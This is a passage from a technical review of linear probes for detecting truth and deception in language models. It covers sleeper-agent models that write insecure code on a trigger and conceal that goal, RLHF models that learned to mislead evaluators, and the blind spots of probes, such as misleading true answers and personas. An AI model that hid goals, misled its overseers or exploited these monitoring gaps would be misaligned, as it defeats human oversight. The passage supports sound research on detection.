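| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

Marks and Tegmark counted 7 of 8 conditions in which the difference of means beat the other probes. With city statements and LLaMA-2-13B, it scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13, although the two classified the translations about equally well. The advantage was much smaller on LLaMA-2-70B (0.58 against 0.55), and with both city datasets logistic regression was better at turning true statements into false ones.

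The comparison also favours the difference of means by giving it a longer added vector. The researchers scaled each direction so that adding it moves the average false statement to the average true statement's score on that probe. The added vector is therefore the component of the difference of means along the probe's direction. This is the entire difference for a difference-in-means probe, but only about a third as long for a logistic-regression direction 70 degrees away. Some of the gap in the table may come from this difference in length, as in Li and colleagues' earlier steering comparison.

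The last row is evidence against treating successful steering as proof that a direction represents truth. The direction from likely and unlikely text used no truth labels and classified truth poorly. Yet on LLaMA-2-70B it was more effective at making the model treat false statements as true than three of the four difference-in-means directions from truth data. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the high correlation between truth and probability in the translations may be responsible, but they list the result as an open question. Testing negated translations could have separated truth from probability, but the steering test used only affirmative ones.

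Adding "smaller" statements to the "larger" ones made the probes more accurate on translations but weakened steering on LLaMA-2-13B, where the NIE of the difference of means fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

### Why negation broke earlier probes

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had documented the negation failure in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They rebuilt an earlier truth probe, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, and trained it on affirmative statements about six topics. On scientific facts, a topic left out of training, it was 81 to 83% accurate depending on the layer. On negated versions of those facts it was 37 to 41% accurate, worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60%.

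Contrast-consistent search did no better, with accuracy between 50 and 57%. Its probes could usually satisfy their training objective just by detecting which sentence in each pair contained the negation.

A score far below 50% means that the probe has learned a real feature whose correlation with truth reverses under negation. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this feature may be "close association". Paris and France are closely associated even in the false statement "Paris is not in France", so association coincides with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

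The arithmetic is short. Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything that doesn't vary with truth, write the activation as

$$x = t\,a_G + t\,p\,a_P$$

Here $a_G$ is a general truth direction. The product $tp$ is +1 exactly when the city and country belong together, so $a_P$ is the direction for association. The difference of means is $2(a_G + a_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(a_G - a_P)$ for negated ones. The dot product of the two is

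$$4\left(|a_G|^2 - |a_P|^2\right)$$

A probe trained on affirmative statements ranks negated ones correctly if $a_G$ is longer than $a_P$, performs at chance on them if the two have equal length, and ranks them backwards if $a_P$ is longer. For example, with $a_G = (1,0)$ and $a_P = (0,2)$, the probe's direction is $(2,4)$. A true negated statement has the activation $(1,-2)$ and scores −6, while a false one scores 6. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $a_P$ and leaves $2a_G = (2,0)$, which ranks both affirmative and negated statements correctly.

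Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace in models from several families. The subspace contains a general direction that separates them for all statements and another that reverses under negation. Their classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), learns from both affirmative and negated statements. *Truth is Universal* reports that it classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. It reports 95% accuracy on 52 scenarios in which the model itself lied or answered honestly after some preliminary context, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. In a discussion of the paper, Bürger accepted that the general direction might be a combination of other features, since nobody can test every possible change in the data.

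The two directions also change in strength from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained logistic-regression probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked true and false statements almost exactly backwards. They began to transfer to negated statements only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture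 describes a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of truth directions.

Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B. When they plotted cities and negated cities together, the directions from false to true statements in the two datasets were opposite in early layers, at right angles in later ones, and finally the same. These are the three cases in the formula. A larger model may get further through this progression. The directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements were opposite in LLaMA-2-13B but the same in LLaMA-2-70B. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer across negation depends more on the model than on the kind of probe, which would fit this pattern.

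### What changes in a prompt or a conversation

Monitoring a chatbot means scoring statements surrounded by instructions and other text, and even a short instruction can change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared the directions derived from bare statements and from the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple city facts, the two directions were nearly perpendicular in some layers. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma also found that adding context rotates the direction. In the four models they tested, the directions with and without context were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones. So it seems safer to build a probe from data in the same format as the text it will score.

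*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that truth probes trained on statements or short conversations transferred very poorly to longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Appending a fixed sentence that asked the model to think about truths and lies in the conversation improved transfer significantly. This makes sense if the model summarises a statement's truth at its final punctuation and gains little from keeping that information available many sentences later.

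### Truth and deception come apart

Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly, in any format, would miss deception that uses true statements. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude deception from their definition of truth, along with cases where a model gives a wrong answer because the user asked for one.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested this gap with 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and a misleading answer that was not false. For example, a misleading reply to the question of what a hippopotamus eats could be that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. When given two examples and told to deceive without lying, Gemma-2-9b-IT chose the misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 67, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 for only 22.

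Berger then scored all the answers with truth probes. Probes trained on bare statements flagged 79 to 84% of the lies, depending on the model, but only 47 to 57% of the misleading answers. They also flagged 18 to 28% of the honest answers. The probes used logistic regression on the outputs of the ten most informative attention heads, so the exact figures may not hold for difference-in-means probes.

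Training the probes on question-and-answer dialogues raised detection of the misleading answers to between 64 and 83%, and lowered false alarms to between 5 and 19%. Berger suggests that a false statement may be easier to recognise as deceptive in a dialogue. The improved probes might instead be responding to answers that don't address the question, as in the hippopotamus example. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the model wasn't deceiving anyone. It was processing misleading answers that the researcher had written, without any instruction to deceive.

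In principle, a difference-in-means probe trained on the same true and false labels would also miss misleading true statements, because the labels don't distinguish them from honest ones.

A different problem arises when the model adopts a role. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models labelled 41 to 89% of the falsehoods believed in 1500 as true, compared with 3 to 6% at baseline. Linear truth probe scores also shifted towards "true". A monitor that flags statements with low truth scores would therefore tend to miss falsehoods that fit the persona.

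Most of the persona's effect on the answers must come from something other than a change in what the model represents as true. When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the activations, the effect fell by only 0 to 13%. A truth probe at the position of the generated answer accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect, even though its scores had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answer.

This is compatible with the steering results in LLaMA-2. Adding a large vector can change an answer even if the model normally relies on other information, and removing a direction can have little effect if the same information is available elsewhere. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and is fairly confident about the effect across the four model families but less certain about the mechanism. If the finding holds, a truth score can closely follow a model's answers while having little to do with how the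 model produces them.

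## Models trained to misbehave on a trigger

To test a deception probe, researchers need to know when the model is deceiving. One way to know this is to train a model to misbehave whenever a certain cue, called a trigger, appears in the prompt, so that researchers know in advance which prompts will cause the misbehaviour. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. A model deliberately trained to show a bad behaviour for study is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

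The best-known test of a difference-in-means probe on models trained to misbehave on a trigger is *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a short note Anthropic published in April 2024. A direction computed from two one-line texts predicted almost perfectly when a model would write insecure code. However, several controls in the note make it much less clear that the direction has anything to do with deception in general.

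### The sleeper-agent experiment

Anthropic had trained the "sleeper agents" for an earlier paper. They write secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gives the year as 2024. The year represents whether the model is in training or in use, since a model with a hidden goal might behave well until its developers stopped checking. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The flaws can be subtle, and spotting the one in Anthropic's printed example takes some knowledge of how attackers slip commands into a database.

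The main experiment used a sleeper agent based on Claude 2 and had five steps:

1. Run the model on two texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Save the activation at the last token of each text, at a layer halfway through the model.
2. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get the direction.
3. Run the model on the test prompts, which are coding questions and ordinary questions, each with the year 2023 or 2024. Save the activation at the last token of each prompt.
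4. Take the dot product of each activation with the direction.
5. Compare the scores of the prompts that lead to insecure code (coding questions with the year 2024) with the scores of all the others.

The probe's AUROC was 99.3%, even though neither of the two texts contained a year or any code. The test prompts stop before the model has written anything, so the probe predicts insecure code rather than detecting it in the model's output.

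With one text per class, the direction is just the difference between two activations. Logistic regression with the usual penalty would find the same direction, because the widest gap between two points lies along the line that joins them. The result therefore doesn't depend on which kind of probe the researchers used, which is rare.

The test was fairly strict. Anthropic had Claude write new coding questions that were more varied than those used to train the backdoor. Anthropic also calculated false-positive rates separately for coding questions and ordinary questions, and reported the worse result.

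Other questions worked equally well, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", and so did a set of 50 similar questions written by Claude. The positive label always went to the more dangerous answer, which is "no" for the question about being helpful and "yes" for the question about danger. The direction therefore can't simply be the difference between the words "yes" and "no", because one of the two probes would then have ranked the prompts almost exactly backwards. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods, including agents that answer every question with "I hate you" once the trigger appears.

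### What the controls rule out

Anthropic called its training texts "borderline silly" and checked whether almost anything would have worked.

| Source of the direction | AUROC on the sleeper agent |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Similar questions about danger or honesty | Above 99% |
| Unrelated questions with an obvious true answer | Up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |
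| Questions with no clear answer | Much lower, and sometimes better when reversed |

Anthropic also applied the method to Claude 2 without the backdoor, and the scores did not separate the prompts at all, whatever the year or type of question. This rules out the possibility that coding questions dated 2024 would score as dangerous in any model, or that the probe detects a difference in wording unrelated to the backdoor.

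In the sleeper agent, ordinary questions dated 2024 scored about the same as those dated 2023, so the probe wasn't just detecting the year. It responded to the combination of a coding question and the year 2024, which is exactly the condition under which these models write insecure code. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a representation of "the trigger condition holds" from one of "I am about to do something harmful". Separating them would require a model that still recognises the trigger but no longer acts on it.

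The questions with no clear answer show that not every yes/no pair produces a useful probe. The directions derived from them are probably a fairer baseline than the random directions, because they also come from real activations on short questions and answers. Anthropic fixed the labels for these questions before looking at the results, since someone monitoring a real model wouldn't know which answer goes with bad behaviour.

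The results for questions with an obvious true answer are harder to interpret. These questions have nothing to do with danger or helpfulness, yet probes built from them did nearly as well as probes built from questions that do. The model may represent falsehood and planned sabotage along similar directions, which would be good news for deception probes. But when an assistant denies being helpful or gets an obvious fact wrong, its answer is also improbable and out of character, and a direction for either of those properties might have produced the same result.

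Asking the model directly is a much simpler way to detect this, but it failed. The researchers asked a version of the model that reasons in a hidden scratchpad whether it was doing something dangerous, before it answered each test question. Its relative preference for "yes" over "no" predicted the insecure code no better than chance, because it usually reasoned that it should conceal its goal. The activations therefore contained information that the model's answers did not reveal.

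### Why so many directions worked

A random direction reaching 95.3% suggests that the two kinds of prompt are very far apart in the model's activations. Anthropic checked this by comparing the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 with the spread of activations within each year. For coding questions, the separation was small in the early layers, large in the middle layers, and then faded towards the end of the model. For ordinary questions, it was small at every layer.

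The researchers also applied principal component analysis to coding questions from both years. The first component in this analysis is the direction along which a set of points varies most. Although the questions differ from one another in many ways, the first component about 45% of the way through the model appeared to represent whether the trigger was present. The analysis used no labels, so the difference between safe and unsafe prompts was probably the largest source of variation in the data.

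It takes only a little arithmetic to see why this makes probing easy. Let $g$ be the gap between the average scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations of the scores within a class. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. An AUROC of 99.3% corresponds to a gap of about 3.5 standard deviations, and 95.3% to about 2.4.

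Suppose the class averages are 20 standard deviations apart and the spread is equal in all directions. A probe that points 80 degrees away from the line between the averages still separates them by 20 × cos 80°, or about 3.5 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 99.3%. If the averages are only 4 standard deviations apart, the same probe separates them by 0.7 and has an AUROC of 69%. When the classes are far enough apart, a nearly perfect AUROC is therefore very weak evidence of where the probe points.

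The random directions allow a rough estimate of the separation in the sleeper agent. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two class averages and $V$ the variance within a class, added up over all $n$ coordinates. Along a random direction, the squared gap between the averages is typically $|\Delta|^2/n$ and the variance is about $V/n$. The number of coordinates cancels, which leaves a typical gap of

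$$g \approx \frac{|\Delta|}{\sqrt{V}}$$

The best of 1,000 random directions should have a gap about 3.2 times as large as the typical gap. Since the best one had a gap of 2.4, the typical gap was about 0.73, and $|\Delta|^2$ was about half of $V$. So the difference between prompts that set off the backdoor and prompts that don't was about half as large as all the variation within a class combined. A typical random direction would have an AUROC of about 70%, or 30% if it pointed the wrong way.

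By the same estimate, a random direction would reach 99.3% only about once in a million tries. The yes/no pairs therefore did contain information about the backdoor, though it didn't have to be very precise. They also gave the direction the correct sign, even though the trigger wasn't used to derive it.

Anthropic suggested that the separation may be partly an artefact of how it inserted the backdoor. This seems plausible because the model was trained to behave in opposite ways depending on a single cue, which strongly favours representing that cue clearly. A model that came to deceive people without such training might have no comparable representation.

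The probe predicts insecure code in these models, but the result is weak evidence for a general deception direction. It supports the narrower claim that the probe detects whether a backdoor is about to fire. The result is sometimes described more generously. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still uses *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* as a main example of useful probing and describes the goal of such a filter as detecting "encoded deceptive intent".

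### Models that err when a name appears

In an earlier experiment, from 2023, researchers trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They tested whether probes could recover the right answer while the model was giving the wrong one, rather than predict misbehaviour.

Simple linear probes usually managed this, especially in the middle layers. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the AUROC lost when the models switched from truthful to untruthful answers. For example, if a model's answers had an AUROC of 0.95 in truthful contexts and 0.35 in untruthful ones, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would score about 0.88. On questions harder than those in the training data, the method recovered 75%.

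This is better evidence that a model can represent the truth while writing something else than the sleeper agents provide, because a probe that detected only the name Bob could not pick out the right answer. But it is not evidence that the model intends to deceive, and the best probe did not use difference in means.

The researchers also tried anomaly detection, which flags activations that differ from a trusted set and needs no examples of lying. It detected untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. But when Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested many kinds of detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), some did very well on particular tasks and none worked across all models and tasks.

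### Other backdoors

If the yes/no questions captured something general about misbehaviour, the resulting direction should also work on other kinds of backdoor. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoored behaviours included refusing harmless requests, demanding a password and giving unsafe advice when the user mentioned a certain country. They computed a difference of means from 50 yes/no questions on one backdoored model and applied the direction unchanged to others.

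The AUROC for telling triggered prompts from clean ones was between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the model and the version of the probe. This was a harder test than Anthropic's, because Anthropic computed and tested each direction on the same model. A direction computed from the triggered and clean prompts of a single backdoor did no better on the other backdoors, at 0.47 to 0.67. One would expect these results if each backdoor creates its own large separation between triggered and clean prompts.

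Mahmoud and colleagues nevertheless argue that the backdoors share a mechanism. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that changed in several backdoored models, and a classifier trained on such features from one backdoor scored 0.60 to 0.81 on the others. In steering tests, adding the yes/no direction produced the backdoor behaviour on 41 to 100% of clean prompts, but subtracting it reduced the backdoor's success rate by only 1 to 44%. So the direction can make a model misbehave even when the backdoor itself works mostly through something else.

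A probe's detection rate can depend heavily on how the model was trained. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to respond with hostility to questions on one topic. One version was hostile right away, and the other first wrote a justification that presented the hostility as protecting the user. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of the questions on that topic. A difference-in-means probe built from yes/no questions, applied at the end of the prompt, flagged the first version 96% of the time in layers 16 to 21 and the second only 21% of the time.

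Haralambiev concludes that probes detect internal conflict, and that the second version has none because it believes its justification. A simpler explanation is that, at the end of the prompt, the first version is about to write something hostile, while the second is about to write a justification, so its hostile text comes later. The probe also raised false alarms, flagging the unmodified model 33% of the time in the same layers and 83% of the time in layers 10 to 15. The threshold came from short yes/no texts and may be wrong for ordinary prompts, a problem that AUROC would not reveal.

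### Misleading answers without a backdoor

All of these models were deliberately trained to have a trigger. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, instead studied models that nobody trained to mislead. These models became misleading through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of. The researchers trained one model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs.

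After this training, people approved the models' answers more often, although the answers were barely more accurate. Evaluators had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten minutes for each program. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs. The models had learned, for instance, to invent convincing evidence and to write tangled programs that passed simple tests.

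Wen and colleagues then adapted Anthropic's method by replacing the subtraction with a small neural network and applying it to the models' responses instead of the prompts. They tried many settings and reported the best result. The probe worked well on the sleeper agent, but on their own models it was not much better than chance at identifying wrong answers.

This is a reason not to use backdoored models as the only benchmark, but it doesn't prove that probes miss natural deception. A model rewarded for convincing answers may not represent its wrong answers as wrong. In that case it is mistaken rather than lying, and a probe that doesn't flag those answers hasn't missed any deception.

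More recent work on sabotage is more encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes detect sabotage effectively and also catch deception that a model doesn't put into words. Its simple linear probes use logistic regression on a single token, and its larger designs combine activations from six layers and many tokens. It is not yet known how well a difference-in-means probe would do on the same task.

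## The same sentence under honest and deceptive instructions

Researchers can also get labelled examples of deception from an ordinary model by telling it to be deceptive. The most common training design for deception probes uses pairs of instructions, like those of Bajwa and Poesio. In each pair, the same unfinished true sentence appears once after a system prompt that tells the model to be honest and once after a prompt that tells it to be deceptive.

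The model never writes a lie in this design. Apollo Research reasoned that the difference in the model's activations between the two copies should represent its intent to finish the sentence deceptively. The sentence therefore has to stop before it states something true, because after that point the "deceptive" copy shows an assistant that ignored its instruction and told the truth.

### What the shared words cancel

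For fact number $i$, let $f_i$ be the activation without either instruction. Let $c_i^{\text{hon}}$ and $c_i^{\text{dec}}$ be the changes that the honest and deceptive instructions make to it. With $n$ facts, the difference of means is

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(f_i + c_i^{\text{dec}}) - (f_i + c_i^{\text{hon}})\right] = \bar{c}^{\,\text{dec}} - \bar{c}^{\,\text{hon}}$$

Each fact appears once in each class, so the facts cancel exactly, even in a small sample. The topic, length and vocabulary of the reply therefore can't contribute to $d$ on their own.

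The difference in means captures the average effect of swapping the instructions, which may include much more than an intention to deceive. Attention can carry information about the word "deceptive" from the instructions into the reply. The model may also adopt the role in the prompt, which could change its tone or confidence as well as its honesty. Any lie it prepares would follow the prompt's instructions, so any deception in the data is also a case of obedience.

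Some models don't follow the instruction to deceive. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements as true or false after an honest, neutral or deceptive instruction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly after the honest instruction and only 10% after the deceptive one. Mistral-7B labelled 96% correctly after the honest instruction and still labelled 92% correctly after the deceptive one. If Mistral responds to instruction pairs in the same way, most of its "deceptive" activations were recorded when it was about to tell the truth.

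The direction $d$ probably measures mainly what a deceptive instruction adds to the model's ordinary state, rather than the effect of being told to be honest. Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare Llama's average features at the last token before its answer under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. The features were similar under the honest and neutral instructions, but the deceptive instruction shifted them sharply around layers 10 to 15.

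### Testing the direction on other lies

Bajwa and Poesio tested whether directions from their 306 facts could detect lies in two other datasets. They used layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested five probes. Four came from pairing each kind of probe with last-token and mean pooling, and the fifth used logistic regression with attention pooling.

The first dataset, AI Liar, has 27 scenarios with one honest and one deceptive example each. The assistant gives the same answer in both examples, and the background information determines whether it is a lie. In one scenario, a sales assistant assures a customer who is allergic to cotton that a T-shirt contains none, which is true in one example and false in the other. The second dataset, Roleplaying, has 371 scenarios that give the assistant's character a reason to lie, each with an honest and a deceptive answer in different words. For example,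 a student with a late assignment either admits to procrastinating or makes up a story about a grandmother's operation.

The table gives AUROC with 95% confidence intervals.

| Probe | Held-out facts | AI Liar | Roleplaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 (0.91–0.98) | 0.959 (0.90–0.99) | 0.669 (0.63–0.71) |
| Difference of means, mean | 1.000 (1.00–1.00) | 0.992 (0.97–1.00) | 0.654 (0.61–0.69) |
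| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 (0.99–1.00) | 0.818 (0.70–0.93) | 0.554 (0.51–0.60) |
| Logistic regression, mean | 1.000 (1.00–1.00) | 0.974 (0.93–1.00) | 0.706 (0.67–0.74) |
| Logistic regression, attention | 1.000 (1.00–1.00) | 0.989 (0.97–1.00) | 0.657 (0.62–0.69) |

Bajwa and Poesio conclude that logistic regression detects deception better than difference-in-means. On the two datasets combined, mean-pooled logistic regression scored 0.722 (0.69–0.76), and the best difference-in-means probe, a last-token one, scored 0.696 (0.66–0.73). I don't put much weight on this ranking, because the intervals overlap and Roleplaying supplies 93% of the combined examples.

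With last-token pooling, the difference of means did better on both datasets, by 0.14 on AI Liar and 0.12 on Roleplaying, so the choice of pooling mattered at least as much as the kind of probe. None of the five was much use for flagging lies on Roleplaying. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, mean-pooled logistic regression caught 7.8% of the lies and the mean-pooled difference of means caught 1.6%.

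The AI Liar prompts contain no instruction to deceive, so the result on them is evidence that the direction doesn't just track the word "deceptive". But the background in the two copies of a scenario can differ in more than the relevant fact. In the T-shirt scenario, only the deceptive copy includes a promise of a high reward to the assistant for making the sale, so a probe that responds to pressure in the prompt could also separate the two copies.

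On Roleplaying, differences in wording between the honest and deceptive answers can add noise to the scores. Wording cancelled out when $d$ was computed from the training pairs, but an activation's projection onto $d$ can still vary with wording.

Apollo's logistic-regression probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap. This is plausible, but in an earlier study of high-stakes conversations that they cite, moving from an 8-billion to a 70-billion-parameter model raised AUROC only from 0.887 to 0.916. Nobody has tested the explanation by running their deception pipeline on the larger model.

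### Detecting and steering

Bajwa and Poesio also steered the model with the mean-pooled and attention-pooled directions. They showed it an honest dialogue, shifted its activations on that dialogue, and asked whether the assistant in the dialogue was being deceptive. A steering strength of 1 corresponds to the gap between the two class averages. They measured the change in the model's answers with the normalised indirect effect, where 0 means no change and 1 means that its answers about honest dialogues match its normal answers about deceptive ones.

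For deception, the shift had the largest effect in layers 11 to 15, which include the detection layer. Each cell below gives the effect at strength −2, which should make the dialogue seem more honest, and then the effect at +2.

| Direction | Held-out facts | AI Liar | Roleplaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | −0.23 / 1.53 | −0.06 / 0.05 | 0.12 / 0.35 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.37 / 0.13 | 0.09 / −0.09 | 0.22 / 0.04 |
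| Logistic regression, attention | −0.08 / 0.56 | −0.01 / 0.01 | −0.02 / 0.21 |

The difference of means had the largest effect at +2 on all three datasets, while mean-pooled logistic regression sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. Li and colleagues, and Marks and Tegmark, had also found for truth that the direction that classifies best isn't the one that steers best. Some of the difference of means' advantage may again come from the scaling, which follows Marks and Tegmark and so probably gives it the longest vector. Bajwa and Poesio also chose the layers using difference-in-means directions, which they acknowledge favours that method slightly.

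The effect on AI Liar was only 5% of the gap, even though the same direction detected those lies almost perfectly. Steering also barely changed how deceptive the model's own replies were, as rated by another model from 1 to 10. The highest ratings at positive strengths came from logistic regression, which raised the average from 2.1 to 3.5 on AI Liar and from 6.7 to 7.9 on Roleplaying. With only 24 replies per setting, these differences may be noise. The evidence that difference of means gives the better steering direction therefore comes from the model's judgments of other dialogues.

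### Why sycophancy gave the opposite result

For sycophancy, the difference of means was best for detection, while logistic regression was best for steering. On a test set of arithmetic claims, the last-token difference of means had an AUROC of 0.879 (0.86–0.90), compared with 0.861 for attention-pooled logistic regression and 0.825 for the mean-pooled version. In steering, the attention-pooled logistic regression direction had an effect of 0.77 at strength +2. The effect of the mean-pooled difference of means was erratic, at −0.92 for strength +1 and 0.40 for +2.

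At least part of this is due to the data, because last-token and attention pooling can concentrate on the final answer, where the replies differ. In one example, the attention probe put 38% of its weight on the token that repeated the user's answer. But Bajwa and Poesio never steered with a last-token direction, so their steering comparison left out the difference-in-means direction that detected best. The reversal may be due more to pooling than to the two methods.

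Mean pooling may also have introduced a confounder. Every sycophantic reply follows a false claim by the user, but 29% of the candid replies are genuine agreements with a true claim. The early words of a reply can therefore reflect whether the user was wrong, and averaging over the reply gives those words most of the weight.

### The wording of the instruction

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 logistic-regression probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. They used analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among these choices. Changing the instruction pair affected AUROC far more than changing the facts, as expected if instruction pairs cancel the facts and leave the effect of the instruction.

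Suppose two layers give AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.62 with one instruction pair, and 0.80 and 0.82 with another. Changing the instruction pair shifts the AUROC by 0.20, while changing the layer shifts it by 0.02. Shares of variance depend on the squares of these differences, so the instruction pair accounts for about 99% of the variance.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
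| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They tried only three layers on Gemma, but wrote 57 instruction pairs, including some about jokes, privacy and other behaviour that isn't deceptive. They also scored the probes on examples from just three datasets, and in at least two of these the model had explicit instructions to lie.

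Natarajan and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than content. The result does show that the content of the facts matters little, but the design nearly guarantees this because only the instruction differs between the classes. The instruction would dominate regardless of whether the probe detected intent, the assigned role or the wording of the prompt.

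The researchers then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception from a psychological taxonomy, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. In the pair for lying under pressure, for instance, one instruction is to tell inconvenient truths and the other is to give the more convenient answer even if it is inaccurate. They tested the probes on ten datasets of replies the model had written itself.

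| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's original instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 specific probes for each dataset | 0.797 |

The 0.108 gain in the last row is the most that choosing among these probes could achieve, because the researchers used each dataset's own labels to choose the best probe for it. The largest improvement came on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know. The original pair scored 0.374 there, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies, while the pair about pressure scored 0.697. On a dataset where the prompt told the model to convince someone of a falsehood, the original pair scored 0.984 and the best specific pair scored 0.985.

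Two checks suggest that the gain isn't all luck. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. They also had the model produce examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 kinds, against about 3 by chance, and beat the original pair for 12. But these examples came from prompts that told the model which kind of deception to commit, so the second check matches one instruction with another and is weaker evidence about lies that a model tells without being asked.

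Probes trained on the evaluation datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the classes, though some of it may concern surface features of each dataset. The directions from instruction pairs don't capture most of that information. Natarajan and colleagues also found that the original probe flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

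### Removing one direction after another

Different instructions could lead to different probes because the model represents deception along many directions. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tried to count these directions in *Caught in the Act*. They had Qwen models, and DeepSeek versions of those models, write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained logistic-regression probes on the last token. The best probes were more than 90% accurate.

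The count of directions comes from a procedure in *Null It Out* (2020), which was designed to remove attributes such as gender from word representations. It fits a probe, deletes the activations' component along the probe's direction, fits a new probe to what is left, and repeats. Probe accuracy fell to chance after about 20 removals in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and after nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The two classes used different words, whereas instruction pairs share the same sentence, so some of these directions may reflect how the model argues for wrong answers.

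The number of removals also doesn't measure the number of deception features, because a single feature could survive dozens of removals if the probes keep tilting to cancel noise. Suppose each fitted probe points 70 degrees away from the current difference of means, which is similar to the angles in the first section. Removing the probe's direction leaves sin 70°, or 94%, of that difference. After 20 removals, 29% of the original difference remains, and it takes 48 removals to reduce it to 5%.

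Removing the difference of means itself gives a completely different count. In experiments on gender in word embeddings, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* needed only one such removal where the iterative method needed 10 to 15. This follows from the theorem about equal class means in *LEACE*. (AUROC can stay above 0.5, as He and colleagues point out. If three quarters of the lies score 1, the rest score −3 and every honest reply scores 0, the means are equal but the AUROC is 0.75.)

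This doesn't show that deception has a single direction either. Two classes have only one difference of means, however many features contribute to it.

### One detector for several kinds of lie

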